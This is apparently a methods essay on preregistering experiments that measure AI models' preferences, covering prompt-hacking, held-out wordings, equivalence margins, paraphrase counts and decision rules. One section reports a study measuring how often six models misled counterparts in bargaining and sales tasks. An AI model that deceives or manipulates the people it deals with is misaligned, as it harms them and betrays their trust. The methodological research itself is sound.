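Running another version of an experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, while an experiment on people would need new participants. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on models are cheap to run and also involve an unusually large number of defensible choices. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor,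 five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than people show, some showed none and some showed the reverse.

That range overstates the problem a little, because the amount of anchoring can really differ between models and questions. But a researcher could still have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

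*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) applies the idea of p-hacking to prompts and criticises researchers for not reporting how many prompts failed before one worked. Researchers can also leave failed answers unreported. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) describes a study that sampled a model repeatedly until it gave a number. In a preference study, resampling like this would make a model that declines nine times out of ten look like one that answers readily.

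Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices can change the results when models label texts for social scientists. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several paraphrased prompts, and used human labels as the standard. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. At least one combination reversed the effect for 68.3% of the hypotheses that did have one.

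They also found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in accidental errors. This is compatible with the first result because, although no style of prompt was reliably better, a researcher who picks a prompt for the result it gives is selecting for that prompt's error.

Suppose a model is indifferent between writing a poem and repairing a spreadsheet, but its answers depend on how the question is worded. Across wordings, the share of answers choosing the poem averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Of 20 wordings, the one most favourable to the poem will typically give about 69%. Anyone who reruns that wording will get 69% again, so publishing the code and the prompt doesn't expose the problem. Only testing new wordings would bring the figure back to 50%.

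Preference researchers have no human labels to check their results against, which puts them in a worse position than Baumann and colleagues. One design choice can decide the result. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, its ranking of countries disappeared.

### What to write down

The table shows what a registration might contain for the hypothesis that a model would rather write a short poem than repair a spreadsheet.

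| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, the provider and the week of the run |
| Prompts | All 120 wordings in full, or the program that generates them |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, reasoning on, at most 2,000 tokens per answer |
| Parser | The code that reads the answers, including what it does with "both appeal to me" |
| Refusals and missing answers | Reported as separate categories, with no second attempt |
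| Primary measure | The poem's share of clear choices, averaged over both orders |
| Sample size | 120 wordings × 2 orders × 10 repeats = 2,400 answers |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 2,400 answers, whatever they show |
| Result that would count against the hypothesis | The 95% interval for the poem's share, calculated across wordings, includes 50% or lies below it |

How a researcher counts refusals can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose a model chooses the poem in 30 of 100 trials, chooses the spreadsheet in 20 and refuses in 50. The poem's share is 60% if the researcher drops the refusals, 55% if each refusal counts as half a vote for each task, and 30% if refusals stay in the total but count for neither task.

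The stopping rule matters because researchers can see the answers as they arrive. If they test for significance after each tenth of the data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template are also asked to state how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts and choosing one is legitimate, but readers need to know about the other 14. If a second model scores the answers, researchers are asked to give its version and instructions too.

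A registration should also specify what happens if the plan changes. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a strict rule, registered in November 2026 on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Any recorded deviation downgrades every claim in the study to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. The rule applies the same penalty to trivial and serious changes, but it prevents researchers from deciding after the fact that a deviation was harmless.

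### Exploring on some prompts, confirming on others

Researchers can't write a good probe without seeing how models respond to it, so they usually explore on only part of their material. A researcher with 200 wordings could draw 80 at random for exploration and set aside the other 120. After trying anything they like on the 80, they register the analysis and run it once on the 120. The 120 can't have influenced the choice of analysis, because no model had answered them when the analysis was registered.

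Nearly identical prompts have to stay on the same side of the split. If one prompt features a Labrador in a puddle and another a spaniel in the same puddle, the answers to the first reveal a lot about the answers to the second. Randomly assigning whole scenes, or all the wordings by one writer, is safer than assigning prompts individually.

Held-out wordings don't protect against a fault that every wording shares. If all 200 wordings are forced choices, a preference that exists only in forced choices will pass the test. To test a broader claim, the researcher has to hold out an answer format or instrument as well.

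Researchers can also hold out the model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering a study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tested the idea with 20 models and 11 set-ups on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a set-up produced a false effect in one model, the effect disappeared in the next model 73.9% of the time on one task and 72.7% on the other. They also registered their own test, and six of seven false effects disappeared in the next model.

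Much of this success probably comes from removing effects that arose by chance. In the diary task, a false effect meant a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time, usually out of 100 pairs. By that standard, 44 of the 184 usable runs in the published results, or 24%, contained a false effect. Set-ups that had produced one in the previous model did so again 27% of the time, hardly more often than average. The test therefore provides little evidence about prompts that bias every model in the same direction, since they would produce the same false effect in the next model too.

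The next model may have different preferences, so a failed confirmation on it could mean either that the first result was false or that the two models differ. Waiting for the next release suits a claim about language models in general, but a claim about one model needs to be tested with new prompts on that model.

### Hung's rules

In the study that compared five instruments, Hung committed four hypotheses and four analysis rules to the project's repository before the main run on 12 August 2026. The rules were:

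1. Report the result for all 15 outcomes as the headline, and beside it the result for the 11 that suited the ramp's intensity words.
2. If some scores are missing, analyse the largest complete subset, name what was dropped and state that the results depend on it.
3. Screen each model with 50 questions first. Include it if it engages with at least half and exclude it if it engages with fewer than a fifth.
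4. Don't recover answers from replies cut off by the length limit, except in a separate check.

Because of the first rule, Hung had to publish two defensible figures instead of choosing one. The share of the differences between models that depends on the instrument was 88% with 15 outcomes and 78% with 11. The third rule was less effective. It didn't cover models between a fifth and a half, though none fell there. All eight models also passed the screen, but three turned out to have too many missing scores. A better screen would have tried every instrument and checked for usable scores instead of engagement.

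The hypotheses also varied in how easily they could fail. The first was that the instruments would disagree more than they do in simulated data with no instrument effect, and Hung promised to report a null result if they didn't. The third, that the effect of the instrument would differ between outcomes, could hardly fail, since 15 estimates based on a few models each will differ by chance.

The second hypothesis, that every pair of instruments would correlate positively, failed. Hung had decided in advance that the paper must not confuse a real disagreement with a reversed scale. Hung reports both explanations and leans towards disagreement. Without the recorded prediction, readers could have taken the negative correlations as just another sign of how much instruments disagree. The paper also lists a research question that Hung planned to answer but didn't, an omission readers would otherwise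 have had no reason to notice.

Hung states that these records are not a public preregistration with a third party. This matters because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history and set the dates on its entries. A researcher can also leave a disappointing study unpublished, and nobody will know that the plan existed. A public registry dates the plan itself and keeps a copy that the researcher can't alter.

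### A registered series on compressed models

An independent researcher used a series of posts on the forum LessWrong to publicly register a study of welfare-related behaviour. The researcher wanted to know whether quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, changes how the model reacts to unpleasant conversations. The first plan was posted in August 2026, before the main run. A forum post is public and dated, but its author can usually edit it, so it falls between a repository and a registry.

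The first study tested Qwen3-4B at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits per number. The primary measure was how often the model left a conversation when it had a tool for doing so. A secondary measure was frustration, which another model scored from 0 to 10 after a user rejected Qwen's work six times. According to the plan, the frustration test had too few items to detect small changes reliably.

Quantisation had no detectable effect on how often the model left. At 4 bits, frustration rose by 0.9 points, a highly significant result, but the scores also varied more from run to run. Without a registered plan, the author could have presented frustration as the main finding and barely mentioned the exits. Instead, the author reported the null result first and called the frustration result suggestive. The plan also required excluding the 3-bit version if its language deteriorated badly, which it did, so its garbled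 text could not be mistaken for distress.

The caution was justified. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because only the larger estimates reach significance. *Study 2 results* reports a second registered study, which used new conversations. Frustration at 4 bits rose again, this time by 1.36 points, but the replies had also become longer or more repetitive. Adjusting for both reduced the rise to 0.61 points, which was no longer significant. The scores did not vary significantly more from run to run.

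"Falsified" is too strong a word for the idea that quantisation makes the model less stable, since the author also acknowledges that the study couldn't rule out a small increase in instability. The first result may have come from the scale. About three-quarters of the 16-bit model's replies had scored exactly zero for frustration, so almost any rise in the average would also have spread the scores out.

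Registration didn't prevent mistakes in the analysis. An audit after the first results found that the software had never excluded invalid answers, although the plan required it, and had used the wrong definition of an exit in one test. With the correct definition, the model's usual decision flipped at 4 bits in 32% of scenarios rather than 22%, but the main conclusions stayed the same. The author also admits being unable to prove that one cutoff was chosen before the results were seen, because both entered the repository in the same update. For the second study, the author wrote and tested the analysis code before collecting any data, then ran it once.

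The second study also shows how to improve a probe without tuning it towards the hypothesis. The old conversations rarely frustrated the model, so the author needed stronger ones. Before trying any, the author set five targets for how widely the scores should spread, and tested drafts only on the 16-bit model. The first draft missed two targets and the second met all five. Because the author hadn't tested the drafts on any compressed model, they couldn't choose conversations that made quantisation look harmful. A researcher studying retirement could do the same by refining interview questions only in the control condition.

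### Objections

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of these experiments is the reason to preregister them, because expense no longer limits the search for a result. Vaccaro is responding to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who write that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistration. Low cost also makes preregistration less of a burden, since researchers who explore for a dollar can repeat the finding on held-out prompts for another dollar.

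Registration need not slow down exploratory work or discourage surprising discoveries, because exploratory experiments don't need a plan as long as they are honestly labelled as exploratory. In the quantisation series, unexpected results were followed up within weeks.

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, or withdraw it, before the study is finished. Researchers can reduce the risk by collecting the data quickly, saving every reply and naming a replacement model in advance. They can also ask a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the run to check whether the model has changed. If a hosted model is withdrawn, others can use the saved replies to check the analysis, but they can't repeat the experiment. With open models, researchers can avoid this problem by saving the weights.

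Researchers can also cheat by running the study first, registering the version that worked and claiming that no data existed, or by filing many registrations and mentioning only one. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicates and another eventually makes every registration public. These measures make cheating riskier but can't stop someone from lying about whether they ran the study before registering it.

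The most serious objection to preregistration is that it doesn't fix a bad measure. If Khan and colleagues had registered only the version without a neutral answer, they would have followed their plan perfectly and still found a ranking of countries. Registration shows that a researcher didn't choose the measure for its result, but not that the measure captures a preference.

Researchers can partly address this problem by registering all 48 analyses in advance, along with a rule for combining them, and reporting every result. The pattern can be more informative than any single result. For example, if the poem wins in all 24 analyses that drop refusals and in none of the 24 that count them, the apparent preference depends on how the researcher treats refusals.

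## Where should the threshold for calling a preference stable be set?

If a model chooses the poem over the spreadsheet under 27 of 30 wordings, one researcher may call the preference stable and another may call it unstable. Each can choose a threshold that supports their view after seeing the data, so the registration has to specify the threshold in advance. The table compares the main kinds of threshold.

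| Threshold | What passing supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flip rate, such as 10% | On average, rewording rarely changes an answer | A few questions may flip every time |
| Flip rate no worse than the retest baseline | Rewording adds little to the model's random variation | A model that answers at random also passes |
| Minimum rank correlation, such as 0.9 | Two wordings produce nearly the same order | All the scores may shift together, and close pairs may swap |
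| Generalisability coefficient of 0.80 | Most differences between profiles would reappear with new instruments and repeats | Any single choice may still flip |
| Result outside a simulated null | Chance alone is a poor explanation | The effect may be too small to matter |
| Equivalence test | The change is smaller than a margin fixed in advance | The margin may be too generous |

Rank correlation can stay high even when scores shift a lot, because it measures only the order of the models. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a test of creativity, asked ten models to describe alien creatures and counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. When the prompt asked for "an organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of "a creature" on "an alien planet", every model scored higher, by an average of 2.4 points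 out of 10, but the rank correlation between the two wordings was still 0.88. *AlienBench* had set its threshold in advance, counting a pair of wordings as stable only if the correlation was at least 0.9 and the scores moved by no more than one point on average. One of 15 pairs met both criteria, though noise may explain some of the failures, since each model wrote only ten descriptions for each rewording.

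*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers to 62 questionnaire items correlated at 0.92 between the official English wording and a paraphrase, but individual models' scores could change substantially.

A correlation threshold can also be too strict if the measure is noisy. The film study *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* required an average correlation above 0.80 both between repeated runs and between three ways of asking which film the model prefers. Repeated runs averaged 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model, and different wordings averaged 0.84 to 0.88. Every model would have failed a threshold of 0.95, even with identical wording. As a positive control, the study also asked the models to recommend a film to a general audience, and those rankings correlated with the others at only about 0.3.

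The generalisability coefficient depends on which models are in the study. Hung's coefficient for five models was 0.348. If the stable variation between those models had been twice as large, the same instruments would have given a coefficient of 0.52. A study can therefore get closer to 0.80 by including models that differ more.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show stability

Suppose a model chooses the poem in 14 of 20 answers to one wording and 10 of 20 answers to another. The difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.19), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 50 percentage points to a rise of 10, so the data are compatible with almost no change or a large one. If "not significant" counted as stable, small studies would tend to find stability even when the preference had changed.

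Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to test for the absence of an effect that matters. No test can show that a change is exactly zero, but a researcher can choose a margin Δ, the smallest change worth caring about, and try to reject two hypotheses:

- the true change is −Δ or lower
- the true change is +Δ or higher

If the data reject both at the 5% level, the change is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at its own end.)

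With a margin of 5 points, the 20-answer example fails the test badly. If the model chose the poem in 70% of 1,000 answers to one wording and 69% of 1,000 answers to the other, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −4.4 to +2.4 points, and the test would pass. With 10,000 answers per wording, a fall from 70% to 68% would be highly statistically significant, but the test would still pass because the change is too small to matter. Lakens also describes an undetermined result, where the data rule out neither no change nor a change large enough to matter.

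In Li and colleagues' paraphrase test, none of the four models shifted significantly. With a 10-point margin, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 would pass an equivalence test, while Jev 1.13, whose interval ran from −22 to +10, would be undetermined. With a 5-point margin, even DeepSeek, which had the narrowest interval, would not pass.

The margin therefore needs a justification. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports a margin from back pain research of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, chosen because that is the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance it had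 measured. A preference researcher could similarly use a multiple of the retest variation, though this would give noisier models a wider margin.

A margin chosen after seeing the data can't establish equivalence, since every result passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would pass, but treats these figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. It calls one result, whose smallest passing margin was 0.427 standard deviations, inconclusive.

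### How many paraphrases are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a model keeps its choice on at least 90% of all reasonable paraphrases. If the true share were exactly 90%, the chance that the model would keep its choice on all of n randomly drawn paraphrases would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 paraphrases and 4.7% for 29. The researcher therefore needs 29 paraphrases with no failure to make the claim with 95% confidence (one-sided).

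If each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of at most one failure in n paraphrases is 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 5% at n = 46. Allowing up to two failures raises the required number of paraphrases to 61.

If the choice stays the same across all n paraphrases tested, we can say with 95% confidence that it would hold for at least a share of 0.05^(1/n) of all such paraphrases. For ten out of ten, that is only about 74%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses an equivalent formula to show that a small trial with no observed side effects reveals little about a drug's safety.

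Requiring a result to hold on "every paraphrase" can therefore sound stricter than it is. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that three kinds of instruction, such as asking for several approaches, made all three tested models reason for longer under all four paraphrases. That is good evidence of a general effect, but for any one instruction and model, four out of four supports only the claim that the effect holds on at least 47% of paraphrases.

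A thousand repeats of one wording still count as one paraphrase, so n is 1. Even if the model chooses the poem every time, the 95% lower confidence bound is 0.05^(1/1), or 5%, so the data support only the claim that the choice holds on at least 5% of paraphrases.

Repeated runs can also make an effect look more certain than it is. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), three runs of the same test differed only because of small variations on the server. Dividing the difference between two conditions by that spread gave an effect size above 30, when 0.8 usually counts as large. The paper warns against interpreting this figure in the usual way.

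The calculation assumes that the paraphrases are independent draws from the wordings researchers might reasonably use. Twenty-nine variants by one writer, all beginning "Which would you rather", provide much less evidence than 29 independent paraphrases would.

Many models that should pass will also fail if the sample is small. A model that keeps its choice on 95% of paraphrases has only a 23% chance of keeping it on all 29. With 120 paraphrases, the researcher can allow up to six changed choices, and the same model passes 61% of the time.

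### Two sets of criteria and their results

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how often six models misled others in tasks such as bargaining and selling. In bargaining, the penalty for lying had 2.31 times as much influence as the framing of the instructions, which ranged from forbidding dishonesty to permitting it. In sales, product quality had 3.35 times as much influence as the framing.

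To check whether this depended on the wording, the researchers wrote two new versions of each framing. Before running them, they set three criteria:

- In bargaining, the penalty's influence must be at least 1.15 times that of the framing on every wording.
- In sales, product quality's influence must be at least 1.65 times that of the framing on every wording.
- In each task, the framing's largest influence under any wording must be at most four times its smallest.

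All three criteria were met. The ratios were 2.83 and 2.80, and the largest influence of framing was about 1.2 times the smallest in both tasks. Zaman and colleagues give one ratio per task, although their criteria applied to each wording. Dividing the influences from the main experiment by the framing's influence under each wording gives ratios of at least 2.5, so the conclusion stands.

The criteria were lenient. The required ratios were about half those in the main experiment, and the last criterion would have let the framing's influence quadruple between wordings. The results passed so easily that they would also have met stricter criteria. But three wordings are very few, and passing on all three supports only the claim that at least 37% of wordings would pass.

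The main experiment also shows that paraphrasing alone is too narrow a test. Wording made little difference to what drove manipulation in the two tasks the researchers checked. But when they ranked the models by how much each model manipulated in each of five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one task was almost useless for predicting its rank in another.

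The researchers also set standards for their scoring software. One scorer had to match human labels at least 85% of the time, but it matched only 20 of 26 (77%), so they dropped it. A scorer with a true accuracy of 85% would do that badly or worse about 18% of the time, so this one may have been accurate enough. Dropping it was still right, because the researchers had not shown that it met the standard.

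AlienBench's criteria for its three model judges gave a less clear-cut result. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen left out one judge at a time and required the omitted judge's ranking of the models to correlate at 0.9 or more with the ranking from the other two. The remaining two also had to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.667 and within 0.1 of the full panel's alpha of 0.913. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.667 is a common minimum for tentative conclusions.

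The alphas were 0.87, 0.93 and 0.94, so all passed. The rank correlations were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.99, so one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, just missed 0.9. The paper's appendix reports the miss, but its main text says all three judges reached 0.9. The miss matters little for the benchmark, because with ten models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can be enough to move the correlation from 0.89 to 0.90. Still, it shows why a paper should print the figure beside the pass or fail verdict.

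The overall alpha also hides a weak result for one of the ten features, sensory organs, where the judges' alpha was only 0.42. A preference study that sets a standard for its total score should also set one for each part it plans to discuss.

### A decision rule for one claim

No single threshold covers everything a stable preference should survive. For the claim that a model would rather write a short poem than repair a spreadsheet, a registered rule could combine four checks:

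1. **Usable answers.** At least 80% of replies in each condition give a clear answer, counting "no preference" as clear. The model also switches to the spreadsheet in a positive control that makes the poem far more costly.
2. **Order and paraphrase.** The model answers 120 wordings, 30 times in each order. A wording succeeds if the poem wins most of the answers in both orders. Six failures or fewer is a pass, 19 or more shows that the true share is below 90%, and anything in between is undetermined.
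3. **Task.** The poem also passes the second check in each of five named deployment contexts, such as planning a user's working day.
4. **Instrument.** The poem comes out clearly ahead on three instruments from different families: a forced choice, a price in extra work, and a queue from which the model opens and completes one task.

The rule treats wordings as a sample from a larger population, but contexts and instruments as fixed lists. Generalising to 90% of all contexts would require testing at least 29, and Hung estimated that a reliable profile would need about 38 instruments. The verdict should therefore list the contexts and instruments it covers.

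| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stable | The claim passes all four checks |
| Stable under a named condition | The claim passes only in some contexts or on some instruments, and a stated condition predicts which ones in fresh data |
| Indifferent | An equivalence test puts the poem's share within 5 points of 50%, and a small improvement to either task makes the model choose it in both orders |
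| Unstable | At least 19 wordings fail, or the choice reverses between contexts or instruments and no stated condition predicts where |
| Not measurable | Too few answers are usable, a control fails, or the results are too uncertain for any other verdict |

The researcher should check for indifference before calling a preference unstable, because an indifferent model will fail the stability threshold on most wordings. To check, the researcher can slightly improve one option and see whether the model now favors it. An even split alone doesn't establish indifference, because a model that chooses by position also produces one when the order of the options is balanced. For that reason, *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) does not interpret Claude Opus's almost even split on a set of aesthetic questions. If a model keeps choosing the same position even when one option is much better,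 the probe can't measure its preference.

A claim that a preference holds under a particular condition also needs evidence for that condition. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated their country experiment on Llama 70B with a different wording, 31 of 60 comparisons between contexts shifted, compared with 22 with the original wording. Context therefore had an effect under both wordings. But a claim such as "prefers the Global South in vlog scripts" would also require the same countries to move in the same direction each time, and a count of shifts doesn't show that.

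### Testing many claims

If a claim must pass every test, it needs no correction for running several of them. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains for equivalence testing, the chance of wrongly passing two tests can't be higher than the chance of wrongly passing either one. However, requiring every test to pass also makes more true claims fail. If a stable preference has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent checks, it passes all four only 66% of the time.

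A study that tests many claims needs a correction. If a researcher tests 200 preferences and none is stable, a 5% error rate will produce up to ten "stable" verdicts on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of claims, which gives 0.025% here. To be called stable, a preference then has to hold across 79 paraphrases without a failure, instead of 29.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value at or below its limit passes, along with every smaller one. For five claims with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four claims pass, compared with two under Bonferroni.

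Correcting for multiple comparisons can also make a model's preferences look more stable. Trhlik and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they looked for shifts between contexts, where a significant result counts against stability. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real shifts easier to miss. A researcher who treated every non-significant comparison as stable would find more stability with each comparison added. Claims of stability should rest on equivalence tests or success counts, with the correction applied to those.

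### Objections to a strict rule

Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, because a preference that holds in 90% of paraphrases is not meaningfully more stable than one that holds in 89%. But if the cut-off is fixed in advance, researchers can't adjust it to fit the result. If the paper also reports the share of paraphrases and its uncertainty interval, readers can apply a different cut-off.

People might fail the joint rule too. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants who chose one bet but priced the other higher would have failed the instrument check, which seems the right result for their preferences between those bets. A human baseline can show whether a model is less consistent than people, but not whether its preference is steady enough to act on.

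Human baselines for consistency are hard to collect. AlienBench compared its models with 100 people, but each person answered one prompt once, so the results give an average but don't show how consistent each person is. Measuring that would require asking the same person dozens of versions of one question. People would remember their earlier answers, unlike models in new conversations, so the same flip rate may mean different things for people and models.

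A more serious problem is that strict rules can miss weak preferences. Suppose a model chooses the poem 73% of the time, whatever the wording or order. With ten repeats in each order, the poem would win both orders on only about 80% of wordings, and the model would probably fail even though the wording has no effect. With 30 repeats in each order, that share rises to 99%. Extra repeats keep chance from looking like an effect of wording, but they can't replace paraphrases. A model that chooses the poem 55% of the time would need hundreds of repeats per wording to pass reliably, so the rule will usually miss a preference that weak. The paper should then report the 55% and not claim that the model has no preference.

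### Matching the threshold to the decision

The right threshold also depends on what someone will do with the answer. Jose (2023) describes how manufacturers use the same zero-failure formula to choose sample sizes, with a higher required reliability demanding a larger sample. For 95% confidence, the number of paraphrases without a failure would be:

| Share of paraphrases on which the choice must hold | Paraphrases needed |
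|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Hung cites a similar convention for reliability coefficients, with a minimum of 0.80 for decisions about an individual case and 0.70 for research. At the 0.70 threshold, criticism and the properties of a successor model would also have passed in that study.

The costs of the two possible mistakes matter as well. Let C be the cost of acting on a preference that doesn't exist, and L the loss from ignoring one that does. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the preference is real exceeds C/(C + L). If ignoring a real aversion would be nine times as bad as respecting an imaginary one, that probability is only 10%. (A test passed at 95% confidence doesn't make the preference 95% likely to be real, so this still takes judgement.)

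Letting a model leave an abusive conversation has little downside and is easy to reverse, so a company can reasonably do it on evidence that would fail the joint rule. Giving a model more autonomy on the grounds that it seems to prefer human oversight would be much riskier. Even Hung's 0.894 for oversight would be weak support for that decision, since it doesn't show whether the models want more oversight or less.
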